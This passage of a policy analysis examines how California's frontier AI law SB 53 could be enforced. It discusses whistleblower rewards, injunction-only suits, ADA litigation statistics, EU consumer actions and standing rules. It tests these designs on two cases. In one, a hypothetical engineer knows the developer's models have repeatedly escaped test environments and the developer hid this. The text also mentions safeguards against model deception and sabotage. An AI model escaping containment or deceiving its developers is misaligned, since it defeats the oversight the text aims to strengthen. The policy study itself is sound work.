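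The state would also need money to pay these rewards. The SEC can rely on its fund because it collects large penalties every year, but California might go several years without winning a penalty under SB 53. It could start the fund from its general budget or charge large developers a fee. If five developers split the fee equally, one $2 million reward a year would cost each of them $400,000, which is less than 0.1% of even the smallest one's annual revenue. States have run reward funds before. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *Annual Whistle Blower Report* covers the state's Fraud and Abuse Whistle Blower Reward Fund, which pays people who expose wrongdoing in government.

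Reports that prevent harm are the hardest to reward. Suppose an engineer tells the attorney general that her company plans to release a model next week without a test its framework requires. The office calls the company, which runs the test and delays the release. The law has worked, but because there was no violation, there is no penalty from which to pay her a percentage, and she would have earned more by waiting to report until after the release.

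The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme already pays for information that helps prevent terrorist attacks, whether or not anyone is fined. For frontier AI, it would be difficult to prove that a report had prevented a catastrophe, but easier to prove that it had led a developer to run a required test, correct a false statement or withdraw a model. A law could set a fixed reward for each of these three actions and have a small independent board decide whether the report caused them.

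Such a board could also make rewards less dependent on the attorney general by paying for well-documented reports even when the state does not sue. Insiders would then have less reason to fear that an official friendly to the developer would bury the case. But the board would in effect be finding that a developer had broken the law without a trial. It should therefore hear the developer's side before paying for a violation, and its decision should carry no weight in court.

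### Bills that protect and bills that pay

Most AI proposals protect whistleblowers but don't reward them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, listed whistleblower protections among the key ways to make developers more open. SB 53 followed that advice but offers no reward. The European Union gives people a confidential way to report breaches of its AI Act and protects them from retaliation, but doesn't pay them.

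The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill led by Senator Chuck Grassley, would bar employers from punishing people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill would not pay people for reporting. The Senate sent it to committee in May 2025, and it had gone no further by June 2026.

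The main AI bill that would pay informants, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, is about hardware. It would reward people who report illegal exports of American technology, especially the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and it went to the House of Representatives (Bill Sponsor, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

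Rewards suit smuggling cases because the authorities have trouble detecting smuggling. Lawfare describes how the chipmaker TSMC reported a violation to American officials only after a research firm found that a processor from the Chinese technology company Huawei seemed to have come from TSMC's factories. By then, millions of chips had reached China. An employee who handled the orders might have reported the problem much earlier.

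The Senate's text, reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026), offers 10 to 30% of the fine collected and has no $1 million threshold. Export fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, so if smugglers moved $100 million of chips, the fine could be $200 million and the reward up to $60 million. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, expects the programme to pay for itself out of new penalties, according to its issue brief *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*. That is plausible for smuggling but wouldn't be for SB 53, where the maximum penalty doesn't rise with the value of the model.

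A frontier AI law could still borrow the bill's procedure, which gives tipsters more follow-up than the SEC does. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible. If it is, the department would have to open a formal investigation. It would also have to update the tipster every 90 days, though it could leave out anything that might compromise an investigation, including whether one exists. To earn a reward, the tipster would have to submit the information under penalty of perjury, and the department could stop accepting reports from someone who had sent several that were not credible.

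The bill restricts rewards for some compliance and audit staff unless they had raised the matter internally and waited 120 days, believed the company was obstructing an investigation, or needed to prevent serious financial harm. A frontier AI version should replace the exception for financial harm with one for danger to life. It should also shorten the 120-day wait, because a developer may release another model in that time.

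## Private suits that can win only a court order

A reward can encourage people to bring evidence to the attorney general, who may still decline to use it. An injunction-only suit lets a private party take a violation to court without waiting for an official. The plaintiff can win a court order and perhaps lawyers' fees, but no other money.

Letting private plaintiffs win only a court order may not prevent abusive suits. It seems to remove the motive, since a plaintiff who finds a missing heading in a safety framework would earn nothing from it. But American disability law has relied on the same reasoning since the early 1990s and has still become known for lawsuits over technicalities.

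### Three decades of disability-access suits

Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 requires shops, hotels, restaurants and other businesses open to the public to be accessible to disabled people. A customer who meets a barrier can sue for an order to remove it and for lawyers' fees, but not for damages. Only the federal attorney general can seek damages or civil penalties, in cases about a pattern of discrimination or a matter of public importance. The Regulatory Review's *Debunking Disability Enforcement Myths* (2021) gives the original limits on penalties as $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones. It also reports that complaints about litigation abuse filled the news while Congress was considering the bill.

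Plaintiffs sued anyway. Ryan's *ADA Title III Federal Lawsuit Filings Fall Slightly to 8,667 in 2025* gives yearly counts by Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that defends businesses.

| Year | All federal courts | California | Florida | New York |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013 | 2,722 | 995 | 816 | 125 |
| 2017 | 7,663 | 2,751 | 1,488 | 1,023 |
| 2021 | 11,452 | 5,930 | 1,054 | 2,774 |
| 2022 | 8,694 | 2,519 | 1,350 | 3,173 |
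| 2023 | 8,227 | 2,380 | 1,415 | 2,759 |
| 2024 | 8,800 | 3,252 | 1,627 | 2,220 |
| 2025 | 8,667 | 3,252 | 1,823 | 1,471 |

California's identical figures for 2024 and 2025 may be an error. Launey and Vu (2026) report that 3,117 of the 2025 suits, or 36%, concerned websites. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) counted 5,006 suits of all kinds in the first half of 2026, the most in any first half since 2021.

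A few lawyers file most of these suits. One firm brought 336 of the 505 suits in Illinois in early 2026, and another brought 121 of Minnesota's 124. The Institute for Legal Reform's *New ILR Research Shows Abusive ADA Lawsuits Skyrocketed* calculates that 18 firms filed 44% of ADA suits between 2009 and 2021. The institute belongs to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns against such suits, but Seyfarth's figures also show filings concentrated among a few firms.

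### Why fees alone attract repeat filers

*The Perversity of Limited Civil Rights Remedies* (Bagenstos, 2006) argued that the ban on damages helped create this pattern. In an ordinary injury case, the lawyer takes a share of the damages. Without damages, the lawyer depends on fee shifting. Federal courts set the fee by multiplying the hours worked by a market rate, and the Supreme Court does not let them add anything for the risk of losing.

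Suppose a lawyer who charges $500 an hour spends 100 hours on each of ten cases and wins six. Clients who pay by the hour would have paid $500,000, but fee shifting pays only for the six wins, or $300,000. Most lawyers will find better-paid work. Those who remain either believe in the cause or have found a way to cut their costs. The best way is to file nearly the same complaint repeatedly, because a lawyer has to learn the complicated access rules only once.

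Bagenstos saw good reason to think most of the businesses these lawyers sued had broken the law. The Justice Department had reached only 107 settlements over access to businesses in ten years, so there was little other enforcement. McBain (2025), in *High-Frequency Litigation*, also defends serial plaintiffs, objecting that critics treat their habit of settling as evidence that their claims are spurious. A settlement is weak evidence for or against the merit of a claim.

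Mass filing would not carry over to frontier AI, because only a handful of developers exist and each writes its own framework, so nobody could reuse a complaint a thousand times. Lawyers would still be poorly paid, and the work would be harder. A lawyer can photograph a badly marked parking space in an afternoon, but comparing a safety framework with a system card may take weeks and require an expert witness. Injunction-only suits against developers would probably be too rare without donors or higher fee awards.

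### What happens when state law adds money

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act makes every ADA violation a violation of state law and lets the plaintiff claim at least $4,000 for each time a barrier denied them full access. Someone who visited an inaccessible café three times might claim $12,000.

In 2017 California had 27% of the country's federal ADA suits but only 10% of all federal civil suits, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. California's minimum payment does not fully explain the difference, since Florida has no comparable minimum and still had 15% of the ADA suits but only 7% of all civil suits.

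Federal judges in California now often hear the ADA claim but decline to hear the state claim for money, so many plaintiffs have turned to state court, where they can still bring both. That is probably one reason federal filings in the state fell steeply after 2021. Another may be that in April 2022 prosecutors sued Potter Handy, by far the largest filer, accusing it of shaking down small businesses. Courts dismissed the prosecutors' case without deciding whether the accusations were true.

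The California Commission on Disability Access' *Annual Report to the State Legislature* (2025) gives the outcomes of 3,611 cases and demand letters, as reported by lawyers. The plaintiff received money in 96% of them and a court order or similar relief in 42%. Lawyers described 1,178 as ending only in dismissal, but at least 1,021 of those must have led to a payment, because only 157 of the 3,611 did not.

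The 42% may understate the improvement in access, since some businesses will have removed a barrier without an order. The commission's data are also far from complete, since it received 419 federal complaints in 2025, while Seyfarth counted more than 3,000 in the state. Still, when plaintiffs can ask for both an order and a payment, they get the payment more reliably.

A frontier AI law that barred damages could also end up attracting suits for money if another statute allowed damages, or if plaintiffs could drop their cases in return for cash. The law would need the settlement rule in the draft permission clause.

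### When the defendant gives in early

A defendant can deprive the plaintiff's lawyer of a fee by giving in before the court rules. In *Buckhannon* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff generally counts as the winner under federal fee laws only after obtaining a judgment or a settlement that a court has made binding. Suppose a restaurant fights a lawsuit for a year and then builds a ramp the week before trial. The judge has nothing left to order, so the plaintiff has not won and the lawyer goes unpaid. *The Procedural Attack on Civil Rights* (Albiston and Nielsen, 2007) calls this "strategic capitulation".

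The Court's majority doubted that this would happen often and dismissed as speculative the fear that good cases would go unfiled. In Albiston and Nielsen's 2004 survey of 221 public interest organisations, 35% said the ruling had made their goals harder to pursue, and only one said it had helped. Groups that brought class actions or sought policy changes were especially likely to report harm. However, these organisations had an interest in complaining, and the survey did not count suits that nobody filed.

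*Buckhannon* also gives lawyers a reason to sue without warning. If a lawyer writes to a business first, the business can fix the problem and the lawyer loses the fee. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed requiring notice before access suits. Bagenstos predicted that such a requirement would remove some barriers quickly but leave even fewer lawyers willing to enforce the law.

In 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Lackey v. Stinnie*, denying fees to drivers who had won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, against a Virginia law on suspending driving licences. The state repealed the law before the case finished, so the drivers never got a final judgment.

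California courts will still award fees in such cases. In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), the company had marketed a truck with false claims about how much it could tow. After buyers sued, the company offered to buy the trucks back, and a trial judge awarded the buyers' lawyers substantial fees although no court had ruled against the company. The California Supreme Court kept the principle behind that award. In a companion case, the California Supreme Court (2004) set three conditions for such fees. The suit must have prompted the defendant to provide the main thing the plaintiff wanted, it must have succeeded because it had merit rather than through "nuisance and threat of expense", and the plaintiff must have made a reasonable attempt to settle before suing.

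A frontier AI law should use California's rule. A developer can usually supply a missing document quickly, so under the federal rule it could ignore a complaint until a judge was about to decide, then publish the document and owe no fees. California also requires plaintiffs to try to settle before suing, which gives the developer a warning. However, a watchdog still recovers no fees if its letter solves the problem before anyone sues.

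### Private claims over misleading safety statements

California's attorney general is suing OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. Private parties can use the same law, but on narrower terms.

Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public, without having lost anything. The Trevor Law Group, one of the firms that exploited this, searched public records for minor violations by garages and restaurants, sued them in large numbers and offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. A plaintiff who meets that test can win a court order and restitution (the return of money the defendant took), but not damages or penalties.

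SB 53 bans materially misleading safety statements. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reserves only the civil penalty for the attorney general and does not mention private suits for a court order. It also says that the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". One such law, the Unfair Competition Law, bans "unlawful" practices, and plaintiffs can generally sue under it even when the statute the defendant broke gives them no right to sue.

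A private claim over a misleading safety statement therefore looks possible. Lily Li, a lawyer, told IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, that she expected consumers to use developers' disclosures as evidence in suits over deceptive practices. Developers would argue that the legislature wanted a single enforcer. But SB 53 has no clause barring people from using violations of it as the basis for private suits under other laws, whereas California's legislators expressly included one in the consumer privacy law they passed in 2018.

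Finding a plaintiff who has lost money is harder. A chatbot subscriber would have to show that they relied on a false safety statement and would otherwise have paid less or nothing. In 2011 California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a suit by people who had bought locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A.", but far more people read labels than safety frameworks. A company would have a better case if its security team had studied the framework before it chose the model.

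A watchdog group might also have standing to sue. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed the California Medical Association to sue the insurer Aetna because the association had diverted staff time to counter an Aetna policy that threatened the association's mission. The Midas Project could make the same argument about time spent correcting a developer's misleading claims. But time spent preparing a lawsuit doesn't count, and a group that exists largely to document violations may struggle to separate that time from its other work.

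Even a plaintiff who clearly suffered a loss could fail, because SB 53 excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI would surely invoke that exception in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where it has conceded that its framework was ambiguous.

### The remedy SB 53 gives employees

SB 53 itself lets only employees sue, and only over how the developer treats them. Under its new remedy, staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if the developer retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

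An employee can ask a state court for a temporary order, for example to get a job back. The court should grant it if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the rule, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. If the employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. An employee who wins can also recover lawyers' fees.

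Regulatory Oversight (2025), a law firm's blog, describes the relief as limited to injunctions and fees. That is a fair reading of the new remedy, but SB 53 also preserves California's general whistleblower law, which covers other employees and allows damages.

None of this lets an employee enforce the safety framework. An engineer fired for reporting a skipped test could return to work while the developer kept skipping the test.

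### Consumer groups in European courts

Under the European Union's Representative Actions Directive, in force in national law since June 2023, member states must designate "qualified entities", most of them consumer groups, to seek court orders on behalf of consumers. A qualified entity can ask a court to stop a practice that breaks one of the listed EU laws and harms or may harm consumers. It need not prove that anybody lost money or that the company was careless. Groups that sue across borders must be nonprofits, have done a year of public work for consumers, and be independent of businesses with an interest in the case. The loser normally pays the winner's costs, so bringing a weak case is risky.

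German consumer groups had similar powers long before the directive. Their federation sued Facebook over how its App Centre asked users for personal data in 2012. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2022 that the federation could sue without instructions from any particular user, but Germany's highest civil court did not settle the case until 2025. Emergency cases move much faster. In May 2025 a consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. The court refused four days before the training was due to start, having found no violation in its preliminary review.

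Article 110 of the EU AI Act adds the Act to the directive's list, with effect from August 2026. A consumer group could use it against a company whose chatbot fails to tell people that they are talking to a machine. It is less clear whether the group could enforce Articles 53 to 55, which set duties for developers of advanced models. Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce those duties, and a developer would argue that this rules out suits by consumer groups. The group would also have to explain how a missing risk assessment might harm people as consumers, which is harder if the risk is a stolen model or a biological weapon.

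### Plaintiffs with no injury

An American watchdog that copied the European approach would probably lack standing in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as potential terrorists. The Supreme Court ruled that those whose reports had never gone to anyone else could not sue for damages because they had suffered no concrete injury, even though Congress had expressly allowed such claims.

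A group that discovers a skipped safety test is in a similar position. The omission may endanger everyone, but the group cannot point to an injury of its own. It might have a stronger case for standing over a missing document, since the Court has sometimes treated the denial of information required by statute as an injury. After *TransUnion*, though, the group would also have to show that lacking the information harmed it in some further way.

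In *Joinder, Not Jurisdiction*, Steinman (2025) points out that *TransUnion* rests partly on the executive's right to decide "how to prioritize and how aggressively to pursue legal actions". Steinman argues that judges could protect that right without dismissing the case. The defendant would ask the court to invite the government to join, and the case would go ahead if the government declined. This is close to a veto design and would suit a federal frontier AI law. But federal courts still dismiss suits by plaintiffs who have no injury, so Congress could not count on them to accept this design.

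State courts do not have to follow the federal rule. California's legislature can let people sue without an injury, as it did under the Unfair Competition Law before Proposition 64. Illinois's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a person whose fingerprint a company had collected unlawfully could sue without showing any other harm. New York's courts usually require an injury. A statute meant to let uninjured people sue should do so explicitly, because in 2022 a California appeals court rejected an uninjured plaintiff's claim under a federal credit-reporting law partly because Congress had not clearly meant to allow such suits.

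The disability cases suggest that plaintiffs will go wherever the rules are loosest. Federal judges in New York became stricter about standing in website cases, and filings there fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. Seyfarth's lawyers believe many plaintiffs moved to state courts and some prolific New York lawyers took their work to Illinois.

### What a court could order a developer to do

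The easiest order would require a developer to publish something. If a court had ordered OpenAI to assign the risk tiers that its *Frontier Governance Framework* promised, anyone could have checked whether it complied. Complying would have taken little work if the company had already run the tests, and if it had not, the order would have exposed that.

An order to correct a misleading statement is nearly as simple, but the judge has to decide what is true. It also raises a free-speech question, because the government would be forcing a company to speak. A short factual correction, such as "we did not run this test before release", is easier to defend than an admission that the model was dangerous.

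Ordering a developer to apply a promised safeguard is harder. A judge might tell OpenAI to add the protections against deception and sabotage described in its Preparedness Framework. The parties could then argue for months about whether the new protections were good enough, and the judge would need an independent expert with access to confidential systems. A narrow order would work better. The judge could require the developer to run a named test and give the expert the results, without telling the company how to build its model.

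The most powerful order would delay a release until the developer had kept its promise. It could cost the developer far more than any penalty under SB 53. If a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue had a new model that would raise sales by 10%, each day of delay would cost it about $2.7 million in sales. A 30-day delay would cost about $82 million, or 82 times the maximum penalty for one violation. For a developer at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, the same delay would cost about $4.1 million. Some customers would buy later, which would reduce the loss, but others would go to a competitor.

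A suit can therefore harm a developer even when the law bans damages. The $10 billion developer would rationally pay up to $4.1 million to remove a 5% risk of the delay, even though the plaintiff had no right to any money. A rival might sue to get the order itself. If the rival picked up a third of the lost sales, it would gain about $27 million from a lawsuit that might cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

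Something similar happened in patent law. In 2002 a jury awarded NTP, a company that held patents but sold no products, about $23 million from the maker of the BlackBerry phone. By 2006 NTP was close to winning an order that could have shut down BlackBerry service in the United States, and the manufacturer paid $612.5 million to settle. The payment also covered future use of the patents, but the threat of a shutdown was clearly worth far more to NTP than the jury's award. Two months later, in another case, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest before granting an injunction in a patent case.

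### Limits on the power to stop a release

Judges should weigh the same things before delaying a model, but a frontier AI law would also need firmer limits. The first would bar competitors and anyone they fund from suing. The European directive similarly bars a defendant's competitors from financing compensation claims. Competitors would keep the claims they already have. For example, a company that loses customers because of a competitor's false advertising has a real injury and can sue under the federal Lanham Act.

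A law can also require groups to give a company notice and time to fix the problem before suing. The European directive lets member states require a group to contact the company first and wait two weeks. That is long enough to publish a missing document or correct a statement. The wait works badly when a developer releases a model without a promised safeguard, because the public would bear the risk during those two weeks. A developer could also break its promises and fix only the breaches that somebody noticed. The right to fix a violation before a suit should therefore cover only documents and statements, and a developer that repeats a violation should lose that right.

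Under a notice requirement, a watchdog that accurately reported a violation would also go unpaid if the developer then fixed it. The law could require a developer that fixes a material violation after notice to pay the watchdog a fixed sum, perhaps $10,000, towards the cost of finding it. Limiting the payment to material violations would keep people from searching for trivial ones, such as missing headings.

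California's disability law shows that optional protections may do little. It lets some defendants ask for an early meeting to evaluate the claim, but only 21 asked for one in the cases that lawyers reported in 2025. Small businesses may not know about this option, though a frontier developer's legal department very likely would.

The last limit would bar emergency orders to delay or withdraw a model unless the attorney general supported the request. A judge deciding within days has little evidence and may not understand the system. Courts normally require a private plaintiff to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. No watchdog could cover an $82 million loss, but California exempts its public officials from posting bonds. So the attorney general's support would be useful even if the statute did not require it.

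The drawback is that a developer can release a model in a day, while a trial may take a year or more. If a court can issue an emergency order only with the attorney general's approval, an attorney general who does nothing again decides the outcome. The statute could require the attorney general to approve or refuse within five days, with brief reasons. It could also let a judge order a developer to disclose a missing test result immediately, even without that approval. Disclosure burdens the developer far less than delay, and customers could decide for themselves whether to wait.

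## Combining the designs and testing them on the same facts

A law can use several of these designs at once. Congress considered such a mix in the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, a bill that would have set national rules for companies that handle personal data.

### The federal privacy bill of 2022

The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) would have let private parties sue, on these conditions:

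1. Nobody could sue until two years after the Act took effect.
2. Before suing, a person had to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the attorney general of their home state. The officials had 60 days to say whether they would join the case.
3. A lawyer who wrote to the company asking for money before those 60 days were up would be breaking the Act.
4. Anyone seeking a court order had to give the company 45 days' written notice. If the company fixed the violation in that time and promised in writing not to repeat it, the request for an order failed. The company could use this defence only once for each violation.
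5. A winning plaintiff could get compensation, a court order and lawyers' fees, but no fixed sum per violation.
6. Most small companies were exempt.

The 60 days gave the government early warning of a suit, but neither official could refuse permission for it or have it dismissed. The limit on asking for money was meant to stop nuisance settlements, but it covered only written requests from lawyers, so a lawyer could avoid it by telephoning or by waiting two months.

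In a frontier AI law, the 45-day period for fixing a violation would let a developer leave out a promised safeguard until someone noticed. The once-only limit would do little to prevent this if a court treated the same omission in the next model as a new violation.

The bill never reached a vote of the full House. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce recommended it in a report, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), dated 30 December, four days before that Congress ended. Stottler (2024), in *"Key" Tam*, blames disagreement over enforcement. California's leaders also opposed the bill because it would have overridden most state privacy laws.

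### Vermont's narrower right to sue

In 2024 Vermont's legislators passed a privacy bill, H.121, that tried to address fears of abusive suits by limiting who could be sued. People could sue only data brokers and "large data holders", and only over sensitive information such as fingerprints or health data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Peak Privacy* explains that a company counted as a large data holder only if it processed data on more than 100,000 of Vermont's roughly 643,000 people. Plaintiffs could recover only their actual losses, and companies generally had at least 45 days to fix the problem first. The right to sue would have expired after a trial period unless legislators renewed it.

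Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill anyway. In his veto letter, Scott (2024) conceded that the right to sue was "narrow in its impact" but said it would make Vermont "a national outlier" and was frightening small businesses. He also objected to the bill's complexity and to its rules on online services for children, which he expected to bring expensive litigation.

Vermont's attorney general, Charity Clark, wanted the private suits. In her *Statement From Attorney General Clark on Governor’s Veto of H.121* (2024), she replied that small businesses were exempt and suggested that Scott might have been thinking of an earlier draft. She argued that without private suits, taxpayers would bear the whole cost of enforcement. The House voted to override the veto, but the Senate upheld it on 17 June, according to FastDemocracy's *An act relating to enhancing consumer privacy and the age-appropriate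 design code*.

Clark's position shows that attorneys general don't always guard their monopoly on enforcement. The veto is less encouraging, because it shows that careful limits may not reassure businesses the law doesn't cover. Their fears should be easier to answer for a law like SB 53, whose main duties fall only on very large developers.

### AI bills since 2025

States have mostly kept private suits out of their frontier AI laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York, unlike California, expressly rule them out. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI law with one that only the attorney general can enforce, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

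Bills that allow private suits tend to concern people AI has already harmed. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would let individuals sue when an algorithm violates their rights under the Act. As of August 2026, the bill had not moved beyond introduction. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* describes a Michigan bill on chatbots and children that would let a child sue only after suffering actual harm, but would let the attorney general seek penalties even without actual harm.

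This division would satisfy Goldberg and Hansen (2025), who argue against private enforcement in the Progressive Policy Institute paper *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* and want private litigation "reserved only for seeking remedies for people injured". But a skipped safety test has usually injured nobody yet, so under that rule no private plaintiff could sue over it.

The most developed hybrid divides power among public officials. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a state attorney general who opts in to receive developers' incident reports "may bring an action to collect a civil penalty". The state must notify the federal attorney general, who may join the case. If the federal attorney general sues over the same violation, the state's case pauses, and it resumes if the federal case ends "without a binding resolution on the merits".

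The penalty is up to $1 million per day of violation, so a safeguard missing for 30 days could cost up to $30 million. The public could report incidents, but the responsible official "may review" the reports and would not have to, which is the same weakness as in SB 53. The bill would also stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on the same subjects, which may or may not cover SB 53. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September.

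A state could therefore act when the federal government did nothing. But a federal attorney general who wanted to protect a developer could still sue, pause the state's case and agree to a lenient judgment that ended the matter.

### Two cases

In the safeguard case, a watchdog compares a developer's framework with the system card for a new model and finds no sign of a safeguard that the framework seems to promise. The developer replies that the wording is ambiguous and was never meant to cover this model. OpenAI and the Midas Project had much the same dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

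In the hidden-incident case, an engineer knows that a developer's models have escaped from their test environments several times, but the developer has disclosed none of the escapes. The example is plausible, since OpenAI's public count of incidents was about a third of the figure it later gave California.

The table applies each design to both cases. The deadlines come from the draft clauses and existing laws discussed in earlier sections, and a legislature could choose others.

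| Design | Who could start the safeguard case | Who could start the hidden-incident case | What they could find out | First official answer | Who could stop a weak claim | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney-general monopoly | Attorney general | Attorney general | Whatever a subpoena obtains | No deadline | Attorney general | Penalty |
| Open citizen suit | Watchdog | Engineer | Own evidence, then the developer's files through the court | None | Judge | Court order, plus any money the law allows |
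| Licence | Watchdog, with permission | Engineer, with permission | Own evidence, then the developer's files once permission arrives | 60 days | Attorney general or judge | Court order, and a penalty for the state |
| Veto | Watchdog, if the law accepts public evidence | Engineer | Own evidence, while the state can use subpoenas | 60 days, with one extension | Attorney general or judge | Penalty, with a share for the relator |
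| Enforcement petition | Watchdog | Engineer | Own evidence, while the state can use subpoenas | 90 days | Attorney general, for reasons a court can review | Official reading of the framework, or a suit by the state |
| Super-complaint | Designated body | Designated body | Public documents, plus any state records the law opens to it | 90 days | Attorney general, for published reasons | Published reply, or a suit by the state |
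| Whistleblower reward | Nobody, since the facts are public | Engineer | Inside knowledge, which the state can follow up with subpoenas | No deadline, unless the law sets one | Attorney general | Penalty, with a share for the engineer |
| Injunction-only suit | Watchdog | Engineer | Own evidence, then the developer's files through the court | None, except five days on an emergency order | Judge | Court order and lawyers' fees |

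### When the wording is ambiguous

Almost every design lets somebody raise the safeguard case, but how long the watchdog would wait to learn what the framework means varies widely. A petition or super-complaint should produce the attorney general's reading in 90 days, though that reading doesn't bind the developer. A watchdog that applies for a licence gets an answer in 60 days, but the answer only permits it to begin a lawsuit. The lawsuit may take a year or more, and the developer might have released several more models by the time a court interprets the promise.

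Ambiguity also affects which remedy is fair. A $1 million penalty is harsh if the developer's reading was reasonable, but an order to apply the safeguard in future is not. Yet if unclear wording always protects developers, they will write unclearly. In contract law, when a term has two reasonable meanings, courts often prefer the one less favourable to the party that wrote it. A frontier AI law could use that rule for orders about future models and reserve penalties for clear breaches. The FRONTIER Act would address ambiguity earlier, by having a federal official set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain.

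### When the facts are hidden

In practice, the hidden-incident case depends on the engineer, because an attorney general has little reason to issue a subpoena until someone discloses the incident. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that advocates argue whistleblowers save enforcers resources by exposing problems faster than outside monitors do.

However, the engineer may not know whether the company has broken the law. California developers report incidents confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, so an employee outside the legal team may not know whether the company filed a report. The attorney general would have to ask that office. In Illinois, by contrast, developers must report within 72 hours to both a state agency and the attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The attorney general can therefore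 check the engineer's tip against the office's own files.

The escapes may not have been reportable, because an escape that hurt nobody may not count as a critical safety incident under the state laws. In that case, the engineer's complaint fails under every design unless the developer also broke its framework or misled the public. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody is harmed. A wider definition would make more difference in this case than any change in who can sue.

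The designs also differ in how much they expose the engineer. A confidential tip or a sealed complaint hides the engineer's name at first, while an application for a licence may go straight to the developer and an ordinary lawsuit is public. If the engineer gives the evidence to an advocacy group instead, SB 53 does not protect against retaliation for that report. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the proposed federal act of the same name could fail to protect outside evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI law.

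Writing about data security, Stottler proposes linking relators' suits to a federal certification scheme, so that insiders who know of a weakness can act before a breach. A frontier AI law could similarly require developers to certify every quarter that they had reported all the incidents the law covers. The engineer could then strengthen a sealed complaint by citing a specific false statement.

### Rewards with a duty to answer

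A reward can bring in good evidence without ensuring that anyone uses it. A petition forces the office to respond, but outsiders' petitions often contain little evidence about hidden failures. A law could combine the two by treating an insider's tip as a confidential petition.

The engineer would send the attorney general records of the escapes and, within 90 days, receive either a decision or a neutral notice that the matter was still open. If the office refused to act, a judge could privately review its reasons alongside the records. An attorney general who wanted to suppress the case would have to defend a bad explanation to a judge who had the contrary evidence.

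The combination could help in the safeguard case too. The framework and system card are public, but the company's internal discussions are not. If staff had asked managers for an exception before the release, that request would be strong evidence against the claim that nobody thought the safeguard applied.

**The attorney general can still block the case.** A judge can reject a poor reason for blocking it, but the office can then look for a better one. The office can also settle for the developer's promise to improve, without a penalty, which leaves the engineer with nothing if the reward is a share of the penalty. A fixed reward would solve that problem.

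The two parts can also conflict. The SEC generally pays only for information that arrives before its investigators ask for it. Suppose a watchdog files a petition about rumoured escapes on Monday and the attorney general's staff start questioning employees on Friday. Under the SEC's rule, an engineer who spent that week looking for a lawyer could lose the reward. A frontier AI law should require payment for any important information the attorney general's office did not already have, even if a petition has prompted an investigation.

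A developer could exploit the duty to answer if a friendly group filed a deliberately weak petition about a real problem. The developer could then present the refusal as official clearance. To make this trick less useful, each refusal should list the evidence the office considered, and anyone with new evidence should be able to petition again.

### A petition that leads to a lawsuit

Federal election law already lets someone whose complaint goes unanswered bring a private suit, but they must first sue the Federal Election Commission. A frontier AI law could skip that step. The petitioner could ask a state court for an order against the developer if the attorney general refused the petition or missed the deadline, but not if the attorney general sued.

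In the safeguard case, the attorney general would have until 30 May to answer a petition filed on 1 March. If the attorney general replied that the office had no lawyers to spare, the watchdog could sue in June and let a judge interpret the framework. If the reply was instead that the safeguard covered only more autonomous models, the watchdog could still sue, but the judge would have that reasoning from the start.

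The attorney general therefore cannot stop a weak claim. Letting a reasoned refusal block the suit would solve that, but plaintiffs would then in effect need the attorney general's permission to sue, and an official could protect a favoured developer. A compromise is to make plaintiffs pay some of the developer's legal costs, perhaps up to $50,000, if they sue after the attorney general has found no violation and then lose. They would not owe this if the attorney general had not responded or had refused only for lack of resources. Without a cap, a developer's full legal bill could bankrupt a small watchdog.

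**A reluctant attorney general could sue just to block the watchdog's suit.** On day 89, the office might sue over a missing date in the framework but not over the missing safeguard. The law should therefore bar the private suit only for violations that the state's complaint covers. It should also follow the FRONTIER Act and let the private suit go ahead if the state's case ends without a decision. If the state sues over the right violation but settles for almost nothing, the petitioner should be able to object before a judge approves the settlement.

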